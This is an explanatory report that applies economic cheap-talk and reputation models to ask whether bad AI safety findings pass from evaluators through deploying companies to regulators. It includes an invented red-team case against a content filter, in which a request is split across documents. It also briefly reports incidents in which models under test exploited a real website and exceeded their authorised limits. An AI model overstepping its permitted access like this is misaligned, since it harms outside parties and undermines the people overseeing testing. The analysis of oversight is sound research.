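# Do bad AI safety results reach the regulator? Reputation and reporting from evaluators through deployers

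## The path of a safety finding from tester to regulator

AI safety evaluation means testing AI models, and examining the companies behind them, for dangerous abilities and weak protections. Companies do much of this work themselves, and outsiders such as non-profit research groups, security firms and government institutes do some of it. The results matter to public authorities, which may be able to demand changes to a model or penalise its maker. But outsiders who get more than an ordinary user's access usually get it from the company whose model they test. That company sees the results early, and an authority often learns only what the company passes on. Economists have long studied similar arrangements, in which advisers hold information that a decision maker lacks, including whether advisers who care about their reputation will tell the truth.

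### The parties and what passes between them

The evaluator is an outside person or organisation that tests a model or audits a company's safety practices, usually under contract with that company. The deployer is the company that puts the model into use and receives the evaluator's findings. The regulator is the public body that can act on those findings. A link is anyone in the chain who receives information and decides what to pass on. A bad finding suggests that a model or safety practice is worse than the deployer would like.

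The kind of finding an evaluator reports depends on the job. Red-teamers look for inputs that get past a model's safeguards. Capability tests measure what a model can do, such as whether it could help a novice plan laboratory work with a dangerous virus. An audit also examines the company, including who approves a release, how staff handle incidents and whether the company keeps its published promises. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes evaluation, which measures the properties of a system or organisation, from verification, which confirms whether a particular claim is true. It proposes audits that do both, with deep access to non-public information. The form of a finding probably affects its chances of reaching a regulator. A red team can attach transcripts of successful attacks, but an auditor's view of a company's safety culture rests partly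 on interviews and judgement, so a reluctant reader can dispute it more easily.

Brundage and colleagues note that the companies training the most capable models often deploy them themselves, in their own products and internally. Under *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act, a "provider" is whoever develops an AI system or general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A "deployer" is whoever uses an AI system under its own authority for more than personal purposes. One company can be both, and the *AI Act Compliance Checker Flowchart* (2025) requires users to complete it once for each role that applies. The law firm Freshfields adds that the deployer's role covers the use of AI systems but not of general-purpose models, and that a deployer can in some circumstances count as the provider of a high-risk system. So under EU law, a company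 that develops a model and sells access to it is primarily a provider, even though it holds the deployer's place in the reporting chain.

A business that builds on another firm's model adds a step between the evaluator and the regulator. Suppose a bank runs its customer service on a model bought from a developer. A finding about the model may have to go from the evaluator to the developer, then to the bank, and then to the bank's regulator, and it can be lost along the way without anyone intending it. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, point out that such businesses rarely have the developer's information about how the model works. They describe how Michigan's unemployment insurance agency relied on an outside developer, FAST Enterprises, to answer data requests about its algorithmic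 system. When the state's auditors asked for data, the agency could not supply it in credible, complete and timely form, and later audits suffered.

### One finding and four ways to lose it

In an invented case, a company is preparing to release an office assistant built on its own model. A filter is supposed to block requests for help with breaking into computer networks. The company contracts a red team, which devises 15 classes of attack and makes 40 attempts in each, 600 in all. In 14 of the classes, only 4 of 560 attempts get through. In the fifteenth, the attacker splits the request across several harmless-looking documents and asks the assistant to merge them, and 32 of 40 attempts get through. The red team reports to the company that the filter fails against this class of attack. Meanwhile, a regulator is deciding whether to demand changes before the release.

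The finding may reach the regulator in softened form. For example, "The filter fails in four attempts out of five when the request is split across documents" might become "the filter was less robust to some complex inputs". A regulator who reads only the second sentence cannot tell whether the filter failed 5 per cent of the time or 80 per cent.

Someone may also omit the finding. If the report leaves out the fifteenth class, the remaining figures are all correct, but they show a filter that stops more than 99 per cent of attacks. Outside readers would struggle to notice the omission if they didn't know that 15 classes were tested. Kalkar and colleagues propose that evaluators record a plan before testing begins and document any later change to it. In the invented case, a regulator with the plan could check whether the report covers all 15 classes.

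A company can weaken the effect of a bad finding by reporting it late, even if it sends the whole report unaltered. For example, the report might arrive three months after the release, when the regulator has moved on to other matters. Testing schedules make this easier. Apollo Research observed in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that, until recently, outside evaluators often worked on the final version of a model shortly before its public release, when dealing with a bad finding could delay the launch.

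Finally, the company can bury the finding. The filter stopped 564 of the 600 attempts, or 94 per cent. The company puts that figure in the summary and the result for the fifteenth class in a table near the end of a long appendix, after pages of reassuring results. The regulator has received everything but may still not know that the filter fails on that class.

The evaluator can do any of these things before the deployer sees the report, and the deployer can do any of them afterwards. It is hard to establish how often either does so. Brundage and colleagues observe that outsiders can rarely tell from public information whether companies or testers "softened or withheld" negative findings. The system cards that companies publish alongside new models sometimes mention outside testers only in general terms, and sometimes leave out their names and methods. OpenAI gave more detail about an outside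 review of its risk tests for gpt-oss, a model whose weights it released. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), it said it had recorded which of the reviewers' recommendations it adopted and had given reasons for rejecting the others, so readers can at least see that some were rejected.

Safety problems can also be disclosed quickly. *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes two incidents from that summer. On July 29, Irregular, a security firm testing OpenAI's models, told the company that a misconfigured test environment had connected them to the internet, where a model had exploited a real website. On August 3, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, told OpenAI that models under test had gone beyond their authorised limits. OpenAI published accounts of both incidents on August 4. However, these were accidents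 during testing rather than ordinary test results. OpenAI could hardly have kept them quiet, because Irregular's case involved an outside party's website and the institute published its own account. By contrast, the invented red team's finding has not yet harmed anyone, and no other organisation is publishing it.

### Deployer, regulator and public are separate audiences

Calling a finding "disclosed" often leaves unclear who was told. The deployer, the regulator and the public can each receive a different version of it, sometimes for good reason. If the company in the example published the exact method of splitting a request across documents, attackers could follow it. The company could withhold the method from the public and still send it to the regulator the same day.

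Some proposals make this separation deliberate. Kalkar and colleagues would give the full report to the company and to a body that oversees evaluators. The relevant regulator or court would also get full access where the company must correct something, and the public would get a structured statement of the result and its limits. The Future of Life Institute asked AI companies in a 2025 questionnaire, *Indicator Survey Responses*, whether they had a written policy of notifying outside authorities when tests showed a model to be unacceptably risky, and "regulator-only notification" was one of the possible answers.

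Existing arrangements do not always include a regulator. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, described its terms with OpenAI in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026). The public will get a report, but OpenAI may ask for confidential material to be removed from it. The complete findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee has some independence from management but is not a public authority.

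A finding can also reach the public without anyone delivering it to a regulator. In November 2026 the non-profit evaluator METR published a *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Any official could read that disagreement online. But METR explained in a companion piece, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, while Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. An official who reads only what is public has to take much of the support for those conclusions on trust. What companies publish is therefore weak evidence of what they do or don't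 tell regulators.

### Who arranges the tests in late 2026

Most outside testing with privileged access still begins at the company's invitation. Kalkar and colleagues describe two routes, in which a company either opts in to an evaluation or commissions and pays for one. Either way, the company largely controls the terms. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) counts an evaluation as independent only if evaluators can use their own judgement and communicate their findings without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the computers and access. According to the paper, the organisations being evaluated control much of that supply.

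After OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access close to an employee's. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October 2026 that Anthropic had begun giving a METR team such access. In November, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as OpenAI's assessors. The pilots offer less than the companies promised. Transluce has six weeks, must ask OpenAI for any further access, and wrote that its position is "not comparable" to an employee's. Researchers who spoke to NPR for *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) made the same complaint about the whole programme. Embedded evaluators may well find more, but what happens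 to their findings still depends on terms that the company negotiated, at least until laws such as the one in Illinois, which requires yearly audits of large developers from 2028, take effect.

### Cheap talk, bias, reputation and equilibrium

Wei Li's *Peddling Influence through Intermediaries* (2010) contains the economic model closest to this chain. In it, a sender knows something, an intermediary relays it, and a decision maker acts on what she hears. Li's leading example is a government that briefs a newspaper, which then informs the public. In AI safety reporting, the evaluator is the sender, the deployer is the intermediary, and the regulator is the decision maker. Four terms from this literature need explaining because their meanings differ from everyday usage.

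Cheap talk is a message, such as "Our filter works," that requires nothing of the sender and that the receiver cannot check when it arrives. The red team's transcripts are checkable evidence because they are hard to fake, although someone can withhold them.

A biased party wants the regulator to take a particular action whatever the truth is. For example, a biased deployer wants the release to go ahead whether or not the filter works. It may not have to lie often, since it can report truthfully whenever the truth suits it. An evaluator who wants strict measures against every model is biased in the opposite direction. In Li's main model, an objective party always reports honestly.

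In the model, a party's reputation is the decision maker's estimate of the probability that the party is objective. The everyday sense is broader and includes the quality of a company's products. A deployer that reports the fifteenth class of attacks may look like a worse maker of software but a better source of information. Only the second effect counts as reputation here, and it appears once the decision maker learns the truth and can compare it with what she heard.

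In an equilibrium, each party's behaviour is its best reply to the behaviour of the others. If the regulator believes every all-clear, a biased deployer that cares little about its reputation does best to send one every time, and the regulator would then do better to discount them. If she discounts them so heavily that they change nothing, a deployer with any concern for its reputation has reason to stop sending false ones, because it gains nothing from them and risks exposure. Between these extremes there can be an equilibrium in which the deployer sends false all-clears with a certain frequency and the regulator trusts all-clears as much as that frequency warrants. This equilibrium may be stable and still leave the regulator badly informed.

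### Why concern for reputation can work both ways

A deployer or evaluator that cares more about its reputation may be more likely to pass on a bad finding. If the company hides the fifteenth class and an attacker later uses it, the regulator will look back at the report, conclude that the company was probably biased, and give less weight to what it sends next time. That loss of credibility matters to a company that expects to deal with the same regulator for years.

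But delivering bad news can also damage a party's reputation. Li cites a 2001 model by the economist Stephen Morris in which an honest adviser who cares enough about his reputation may avoid a true message if the decision maker associates it with biased advisers. Suppose the regulator suspects that some red teams exaggerate danger to promote stricter rules. A careful red team with 32 successful attacks out of 40 might then understate how serious they are to avoid looking alarmist. Evaluators also have a reputation among clients, and a client may prefer an evaluator that says less about the problems it finds.

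A finding passes through both the red team and the company before it reaches the regulator. When the filter fails and she finds no mention of the fifteenth class in her file, she may not know whether the red team played it down or the company removed it. Each can expect some of the suspicion to fall on the other.

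## When concern for reputation makes a single adviser honest

In the simplest case, the evaluator tests an AI model and reports directly to the regulator, with no company in between. If a bad finding doesn't reach the regulator, the evaluator is responsible. In this case, the evaluator also sends only a verdict, without transcripts or logs, so the report is cheap talk. Economists first studied cheap talk from advisers who had no reputation to protect.

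### What advice can convey without reputation

In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) considered an adviser who knows some quantity, such as how dangerous a model is, and a decision maker who does not. The two want somewhat different things. In equilibrium the adviser does not reveal the exact figure. He divides the possible range into intervals and reveals, in effect, only which interval the truth lies in. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in their *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, repaired errors in the proof that such equilibria exist, but the theorem stands.)

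An example shows why the regulator can't rely on exact figures. Suppose danger is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. The regulator wants restrictions to match the danger, and the evaluator wants them 0.1 lighter. If the regulator believed exact figures, the evaluator would subtract 0.1 from each. The regulator would expect this and add 0.1 back, so the evaluator would subtract more.

A coarser message can still be honest. Suppose the evaluator says "low" when danger is below 0.7 and "high" when it is above. The regulator sets restrictions at the average danger in each interval, 0.35 or 0.85. An evaluator who has measured exactly 0.7 would like restrictions of 0.6, which is equally far from both responses, so it gains nothing by switching words. Below 0.7 it prefers "low" and above 0.7 it prefers "high", so it reports the correct interval. But the regulator cannot distinguish a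 danger of 0.1 from one of 0.6.

How much information gets through depends on how far apart the two parties' preferences are. In this example, a gap of 0.01 allows up to seven intervals, while a gap of 0.25 or more allows only one, so the report conveys nothing. Crawford and Sobel found more generally that, when the parties settle on the most informative equilibrium, the decision maker does better as their preferences become more similar. At the extreme, a regulator should ignore the verdicts of an evaluator known to want approval whatever the truth is. Its verdicts become useful only if she thinks it might be objective or if she can penalize it later for misleading her.

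### Building credibility and spending it

In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) studied a decision maker who deals repeatedly with an adviser whose motives she is unsure of. The adviser becomes credible by repeatedly supplying accurate and valuable information. Even an adviser with bad motives therefore has a reason to be accurate for a while, because credibility will make a later lie more effective. Sobel also described when it is in an adviser's interest to "cash in" on a reputation. For instance, an evaluator might report faithfully on several minor releases and then clear a dangerous flagship model. A good record is therefore weaker evidence of good motives than it looks, particularly if the evaluator built it on cases where little was at stake.

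If the adviser's information is perfect, one false report exposes him. AI tests are not perfect, and an evaluator that wrongly clears a model can say that the test missed the problem. Bénabou and Laroque (1992) added such errors to Sobel's theory in *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets*. Their advisers are insiders and market gurus who profit by distorting what they tell investors. Because honest advisers are sometimes wrong too, a dishonest one can mislead the market repeatedly without being fully found out. Bénabou and Laroque concluded that where truthfulness is hard to verify, reputation may not be enough, and insider trading may need to be restricted. A comparable rule for evaluators would limit their stake in the test's outcome.

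### How often a biased evaluator reports a bad result

Li's model makes it possible to calculate how much honesty reputation buys. In the version without an intermediary, the steps are as follows.

The AI model is safe or unsafe with equal probability. The evaluator runs a test that gives the right answer with probability p. The evaluator is objective with probability θ (theta), and in that case it reports whatever the test showed. Otherwise it is biased and wants approval. A biased evaluator always reports a clean result, since that suits it, and reports a bad result with probability x. The regulator does not know which kind of evaluator she has. From her point of view, a bad result reaches her with probability

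n = θ + (1 − θ)x,

which is the evaluator's pass-on rate. She then decides how permissive to be on a scale from 0 to 1, and does best to choose the probability that the model is safe. Later she learns whether it really was safe and revises her estimate that the evaluator is objective. A biased evaluator's payoff is her permissiveness plus α (alpha) times its reputation after that revision. With α = 1, ten percentage points of permissiveness are worth the same to it as ten points of reputation.

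Now suppose a biased evaluator holds a bad result. If it reports the result, the regulator knows the report is genuine, because nobody in this version invents bad results, and she puts the probability that the model is safe at 1 − p. If it sends a clean report, she allows for the chance that the report hides something and puts the probability at (1 − (1 − p)n)/(2 − n). The gain from hiding the result is the difference between the two, which simplifies to

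(2p − 1)/(2 − n).

Against this stands the loss of reputation. A bad report raises the evaluator's reputation to θ/n, because objective evaluators send bad reports more often than biased ones. A clean report lowers it, and lowers it much further if the model turns out to be unsafe. The evaluator has seen a bad result, so it expects that outcome with probability p. Weighing the two possible outcomes gives an expected cost of

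αθ(1 − n)/n × [p/(1 − pn) + (1 − p)/(1 − (1 − p)n)].

A biased evaluator tells the truth with probability x. If lying gains it more than it loses in reputation even when the regulator expects every biased evaluator to lie, x is zero. Otherwise x is the value at which the gain and the loss are equal. This probability is always less than 1, because if biased evaluators always told the truth, the regulator would fully believe a clean report and the report would not hurt the evaluator's reputation, so a biased evaluator would gain by lying.

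If an evaluator is equally likely to be objective or biased (θ = 0.5), the test is right nine times in ten (p = 0.9) and α = 1, solving the equations gives x of about 0.32 and n of about 0.66. Out of 100 bad results, objective evaluators report all 50 of theirs, while biased evaluators report 16 of theirs and leave the other 34 unreported.

The regulator allows for the chance that the evaluator is biased. After a clean report she puts the probability of safety at 0.70, rather than the 0.90 she would assign if she knew the evaluator was objective. After a bad report she puts it at 0.10, so hiding a bad result raises her estimate by 0.60. The evaluator's reputation starts at 0.50 and rises to 0.76 after a bad report. After a clean report, it falls to 0.12 if the model proves unsafe and to 0.48 if the model proves safe. A biased evaluator with a bad result therefore expects hiding it to leave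 its reputation 0.60 lower than reporting it would, which exactly offsets the gain.

Her uncertainty about whether the evaluator is objective still makes the report less useful to her. With no report, her average squared error would be 0.25. A report from an evaluator she knew to be objective would reduce it to 0.09, but this evaluator's report reduces it only to 0.17, so she gets about half the benefit of the test.

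The table shows what happens when one quantity changes and the other two stay as they were.

| Change from the worked case | Share of bad results a biased evaluator reports (x) | Pass-on rate (n) |
|---|---|---|
| None (θ = 0.5, p = 0.9, α = 1) | 0.32 | 0.66 |
| Weight on reputation α = 0.6 | 0 | 0.50 |
| α = 2 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| α = 5 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Prior reputation θ = 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| θ = 0.3 | 0.28 | 0.49 |
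| θ = 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| θ = 0.9 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Test accuracy p = 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| p = 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.71 |
| p = 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

More concern for reputation makes an evaluator more honest, but only above a threshold. In the worked case, a biased evaluator hides every bad result if its concern for reputation, α, is below about 0.61, so modest concern may have no effect.

Biased evaluators are most honest when their reputation is middling. At θ = 0.1 the regulator already distrusts the evaluator, so a biased one has little reputation left to lose. At θ = 0.9 she believes clean reports, so a false one is very effective, and if the model later fails she blames much of the failure on the test. Her estimate of the probability that the evaluator is objective falls only to 0.47, even though every biased evaluator lies in this case. The overall pass-on rate still rises with θ because fewer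 evaluators are biased. But a regulator who relaxes her scrutiny of highly regarded evaluators does so where a biased one would be most tempted to lie.

More surprisingly, a better test can produce more lying. A biased evaluator reports 68 per cent of its bad results when the test is right six times in ten, but only 32 per cent when it is right nine times in ten. Li identifies two opposing effects. A better test makes a clean report more persuasive to the regulator, so a false one is more valuable to the evaluator. It also makes honest errors rarer, so a false report that comes to light is stronger evidence of bias. The first effect dominates when tests are poor. The second dominates only when tests are very accurate and the evaluator cares enough about its reputation. It never dominates for an evaluator with α = 0.6, which reports about 16 per cent of its bad results when p is 0.75 and none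 when p is 0.9.

In the worked case, better tests still help the regulator, even though they lead to more lying. The regulator's average squared error falls from 0.24 to 0.17 as accuracy rises from 0.6 to 0.9, and to 0.125 with a perfect test. But because of the lying, the regulator may get only part of the benefit of improvements in the science of evaluation.

### When an honest report looks biased

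The analysis so far assumes that objective evaluators are honest. Morris (2001) drops this assumption in *Political Correctness*. His good adviser wants what the decision maker wants, but she will lie if that helps achieve it. His bad adviser always wants the same action, and everyone knows which one. Either one advises on two decisions in succession, with imperfect information each time, and the truth about the first comes out before the second.

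The argument works backwards from the second decision, when advisers no longer have a reason to protect their reputations. At that point, a good adviser tells the truth and a bad one pushes her agenda. The more the decision maker trusts the adviser, the more closely she follows the advice. Both kinds of adviser therefore want to have her trust before that decision, the good one because she wants her honest advice to count.

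In the first decision, the bad adviser must send the message that favours her agenda more often than the good adviser does. Otherwise sending it would not harm her reputation, and she would always send it. So the message damages the reputation of anyone who sends it, even if it turns out to be true. In the worked case above, for example, the evaluator's reputation fell slightly, from 0.50 to 0.48, after a clean report on a model that really was safe.

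A good adviser whose evidence supports the suspect message can tell the truth and improve the present decision, or lie and have more influence later. If the later decision matters enough, she lies. As good advisers avoid the message, it becomes a stronger sign of bias and less persuasive, so the bad adviser stops sending it too. Morris proved that once the later decision is important enough relative to the present one, the first round of advice conveys nothing. The decision maker understands this, so her decisions are not skewed on average, but she makes them with less information.

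For AI evaluation, the consequences depend on which bias the regulator suspects. Suppose she thinks a red team is as likely to be alarmist as objective, and that alarmists report danger whatever they find. The test is again right nine times in ten. If the red team reports a true bad finding and the model later proves unsafe, her probability that the team is objective falls from 0.50 to 0.47. If it sends a clean report instead, she concludes that it is objective, because an alarmist would never do that, and she keeps that view even after the model proves unsafe. Even an honest red team that wants her estimate to be accurate (again measured by squared error) would do better to suppress the finding once its weight on reputation passes about 1. In practice it would probably soften the finding instead.

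If the regulator instead suspects that the evaluator serves industry, a clean report raises suspicion, and an honest evaluator may withhold it or stress leftover concerns about a model that passed. Bad findings reach the regulator easily, but they are less informative, because she cannot tell a dangerous model from one that an evaluator was afraid to clear. Chen and Ishida (2015) showed in *Careerist experts and political incorrectness* that reputation can also push unbiased experts towards the suspect position in some circumstances, so even the direction of the effect is not certain.

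Morris identified three effects of letting a decision maker judge her adviser by past advice: bad advisers behave better in the meantime, she learns something about whom to trust, and good advisers may stop saying what they know. Any of the three can dominate. If the present decision matters more than the later one, good advisers tell the truth and she gains overall. An evaluator would be most likely to hold back a finding that seems minor, to save its credibility for something bigger.

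Li sets the strength of the discipline on bad advisers by assuming a value for α. In Morris's theory, reputation matters only because advisers want people to listen to them later, which is a fairly weak motive. In one of his examples, where the information is right three times in four and the two decisions matter equally to the bad adviser, she always lies in the first round, whatever her starting reputation. When the second decision matters ten times as much to her as the first, she sometimes tells the truth, mostly when her reputation is middling. The hope of being believed next time may therefore do little to restrain a biased evaluator unless much larger decisions lie ahead or it also has business to lose.

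The breakdown of honest advice depends on some fairly strict conditions, which Morris set out:

- The information has to be hard to prove. If an adviser can later show what she saw, concern for reputation can enforce the truth.
- The decision maker has to know the direction of the possible bias. If she suspects equal bias in both directions, and only two verdicts are possible, honest advisers can report truthfully. With a finer scale, reports bunch in the middle. A regulator who receives a great many "moderate risk" ratings might wonder about this.
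- Good advisers have to care about the outcome and not about honesty as such. One who dislikes lying for its own sake is more likely to stay truthful, which is a reason to take an evaluator's professional norms seriously.

### Advisers who want to look competent

An evaluator with no agenda, whom nobody suspects of having one, may still want people to think it is good at testing. *Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) examines this motive. The expert in its model doesn't care what the decision maker does and wants only to appear well informed. He usually doesn't report honestly, even though the decision maker judges him by comparing his report with what later happens.

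Their simplest example has two possible states and two possible test results, and the expert does not know how able he is. Reporting truthfully is an equilibrium only if the prior belief about the state is no more extreme than the expected accuracy of the test. Suppose the test is right 80 per cent of the time on average, and everyone initially thinks the model has a 70 per cent chance of being safe. After a bad result, the evaluator puts the chance that the model is unsafe at about 63 per cent. A bad report is then more likely to prove right than a good one, so the evaluator sends it. If everyone initially puts the chance that the model is safe at 90 per cent instead, the chance that it is unsafe after the same bad result is only 31 per cent. An evaluator who wants to be right would then report that the model is safe. The regulator knows this, so she learns nothing from the report.

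That is a serious problem for safety testing, because the regulator would surely want to know that the chance of danger has risen from 10 to 31 per cent. With a wider range of possible results, full honesty is impossible except in special cases. In the paper's main examples, experts shade their reports towards what everyone expected beforehand, because they fear that an extreme report will look like the product of a poor test. Hiring several evaluators does not necessarily help. If their errors are independent and each cares only about its own reputation with the regulator, they report just as they would alone.

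Whether this holds back bad findings depends on what people expect. If a company's last four models passed, an evaluator that finds a serious flaw in the fifth may suspect its own method and play the result down. After a summer in which models under test broke into outside systems, a clean result may now be more surprising than a flaw. Ottaviani and Sørensen found that experts who know their own ability can also err in the other direction. They exaggerate if the decision maker expects their overall judgement and not just the raw result, because abler experts tend to hold more extreme views.

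Regulators probably doubt both the competence and the impartiality of evaluators. In *Good Lies*, Pavesi and Scotti (2017) combined these two doubts and found that some information always gets through if the expert cares enough about reputation and the prior belief about the state is not too extreme. Both biased and unbiased experts may even report truthfully, since a correct report is evidence of skill. The collapse that Morris described thus depends on the decision maker having no doubts about competence. Under the same conditions, however, there can also be an equilibrium in which unbiased experts never give the advice that a biased expert would prefer.

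Universal honesty also has a drawback: when biased and unbiased experts all report truthfully, the decision maker learns who is skilled but not who is biased. Pavesi and Scotti show that a decision maker who cares mainly about future decisions can be better off if biased experts sometimes lie, because she can then identify and replace them. A regulator whose evaluators have all been accurate so far may still not know which of them would clear a dangerous model if the stakes were high enough.

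## What changes when a deployer passes on the evaluator's report

Li's main model adds a deployer between the evaluator and the regulator but otherwise changes almost nothing from the direct case, so comparing the two isolates the deployer's effect.

### The two-link model

Events run in this order:

1. The evaluator tests the AI model.
2. The evaluator tells the deployer that the result was clean or bad.
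3. The deployer, who has no information of its own, tells the regulator that the result was clean or bad.
4. The regulator decides how permissive to be.
5. She learns whether the model really was safe and revises her estimates that the evaluator and the deployer are objective. She never learns what the evaluator told the deployer.

The test is again right with probability p, and α is again the weight that a biased party puts on its own reputation. Each party is objective with probability θ, independently of the other. An objective deployer repeats the evaluator's report, while a biased deployer, like a biased evaluator, wants approval. The values of θ and α can differ between the parties, but the examples below use the same values for both unless otherwise noted.

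A biased party always passes on a clean result. If biased deployers played down good news to look objective, a clean report would be both believable and a sign of objectivity, so they would all want to send one. Li uses this argument to show that, whenever messages carry any information, biased parties distort only the bad findings.

We still have to determine how often biased parties pass on bad findings. If a party does so with probability x when it is biased, its overall pass-on rate is n = θ + (1 − θ)x, as in the direct case. Both the evaluator and the deployer must pass on a finding for it to reach the regulator, so the probability that it does, N, is the product of their pass-on rates.

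### The gain from hiding a bad finding, and the cost

As in the direct case, a bad finding that reaches the regulator is certainly genuine, and she puts the probability of safety at 1 − p.

A clean report is harder to interpret. If the model is safe, the test goes wrong with probability 1 − p and the bad result gets through with probability N, so a clean report arrives with probability 1 − (1 − p)N. If the model is unsafe, a clean report arrives with probability 1 − pN. Safe and unsafe models are equally common, so after a clean report the probability of safety is (1 − (1 − p)N)/(2 − N). Subtracting 1 − p gives the gain from hiding a bad finding:

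(2p − 1)/(2 − N).

The cost is the reputation a party gives up. When a bad finding arrives, both parties must have passed it on, and each one's reputation rises to θ/n, where n is its own pass-on rate. When a clean report arrives and the model proves unsafe, the regulator asks how likely that was if the party was objective. An objective party would have passed on any bad finding, so only the other party, whose pass-on rate is N/n, could have stopped it. The party's reputation becomes θ(1 − pN/n)/(1 − pN), which is lower than θ/n by

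θ(1 − n)/n × 1/(1 − pN).

If the model proves safe instead, the same calculation applies with 1 − p in place of p. A party that knows of a bad finding expects the model to prove unsafe with probability p, so its expected reputational cost is

αθ(1 − n)/n × [p/(1 − pN) + (1 − p)/(1 − (1 − p)N)].

Only the evaluator has to decide without knowing whether the deployer will pass the finding on. If the deployer is going to hide it, the regulator receives a clean report whatever the evaluator does, so a biased evaluator need only consider the case in which the deployer would pass it on. Its possible gain and loss are then exactly those above, so the same two formulas apply to both parties.

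Li proved that under these conditions there is only one equilibrium in which messages are informative. In it, a biased party either hides every bad finding or passes on just enough of them to make the gain and the loss equal. When both parties are more likely to be biased than objective, there is also an equilibrium in which the regulator ignores everything she hears. No such equilibrium exists when the evaluator reports directly. Li sets it aside because biased parties and the regulator all do worse in it.

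### Why shared blame outweighs lost credibility

The deployer's presence affects a biased evaluator's incentive to be honest in two opposite ways. The regulator knows that the deployer may have altered the message, so she gives a clean report less weight. The evaluator therefore gains less by hiding a bad finding, which encourages honesty. Li calls this the credibility reducing effect. But if the model later proves unsafe, the regulator may think that the deployer hid the finding, so the evaluator loses less reputation. This is the blame sharing effect, and it discourages honesty. It is not obvious which effect should be stronger.

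In the earlier worked case, with θ = 0.5, p = 0.9 and α = 1, a biased evaluator reporting directly passed on 32 per cent of its bad results, which gave a pass-on rate of 0.66. The gain and the loss from hiding a bad result were both 0.60. Adding a deployer that also has a pass-on rate of 0.66 lowers the gain to 0.51 and the loss to 0.41, if the evaluator has not yet changed its behaviour. The gain now exceeds the loss, so biased evaluators hide more bad results.

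The cost falls further because the regulator acts first and judges the parties later, when she knows more. The table shows how she would explain a clean report at each point.

| Explanation of a clean report | When she acts | After the model proves unsafe | After the model proves safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test result was clean | 64% | 16% | 94% |
| The evaluator hid a bad result | 22% | 50% | 4% |
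| The deployer hid a bad result | 14% | 33% | 2% |

When she acts, she puts only a 14 per cent probability on the deployer having hidden a bad result, and the gain from hiding falls by the same proportion.

If the model proves unsafe after a clean report, somebody probably hid a bad result, because the test is right nine times in ten. The regulator now puts the probability that the deployer hid it at 33 per cent and the probability that the evaluator lied at 50 per cent. If the evaluator had reported directly, there would be nobody else to suspect, and she would put the probability that it had lied at 75 per cent. The evaluator's reputation therefore falls to 0.33 instead of 0.12. This loss is 33 per cent smaller than under direct reporting, which is exactly the probability that the deployer hid the result.

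If the model proves safe, the deployer does almost nothing to shield the evaluator's reputation. But an evaluator with a bad result thinks this outcome is unlikely and has little reputation to lose if it happens. Nearly all the reputation it expects to lose by lying comes from the case in which the model is unsafe, where blame sharing is strongest.

The deployer benefits in the same way. Neither party needs to accuse the other, or even to know that the other is biased.

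### Where the two parties settle

When the evaluator hides more bad findings, it becomes a more plausible culprit, so less suspicion falls on the deployer. The deployer then hides more too, and the cycle continues until each party again gains as much as it loses by hiding a finding. In the worked case, each biased party then passes on about 19 per cent of the bad findings it receives, down from 32 per cent. Each party's overall pass-on rate is about 0.59, and the probability that a bad finding reaches the regulator is about 0.35.

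Suppose the tests produce 100 bad findings. Objective evaluators have 50 of them and report them all. Biased evaluators have the other 50, of which they report 9 and hide 41. Biased deployers then hide 24 of the 59 findings that reach a deployer, so the regulator hears of 35. She would have heard of 66 if evaluators had reported to her directly.

Most of this drop comes from having two filters instead of one. Two filters that each let through 66 per cent would together let through 44 per cent, even if nobody's behaviour had changed. Blame sharing causes the further fall from 44 to 35 per cent. A regulator would miss this further fall if it estimated the deployer's effect from how honest evaluators are when they report directly.

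Under the formulas, a bad finding that arrives raises each party's reputation from 0.50 to 0.84. After a clean report, it falls to 0.34 if the model proves unsafe and to 0.49 if it proves safe. A biased party that hides a bad finding therefore expects a reputation of about 0.36, which is 0.49 lower than if the finding had arrived. Hiding the finding also raises permissiveness by 0.49, so the gain matches the loss, as it should in equilibrium.

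When the deployer passes on a clean report, the regulator puts the probability of safety at about 0.59, compared with 0.70 when the evaluator reports directly and 0.90 when everyone is honest. Clean reports make up 82 per cent of those she receives, compared with 67 per cent under direct reporting, although only half the tests are clean. Her average squared error is about 0.22, so she gets roughly a fifth of the benefit of the test, compared with half under direct reporting.

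The next table compares the direct report with the two-link chain when one quantity changes for both parties and the others stay the same.

| Change from the worked case | Share of bad results a biased evaluator reports: directly | Through a deployer | Probability that a bad finding reaches the regulator: directly | Through a deployer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (θ = 0.5, p = 0.9, α = 1) | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.66 | 0.35 |
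| Weight on reputation α = 0.65 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| α = 2 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| α = 5 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Prior reputation θ = 0.3 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| θ = 0.7 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Test accuracy p = 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| p = 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| p = 1 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.30 |

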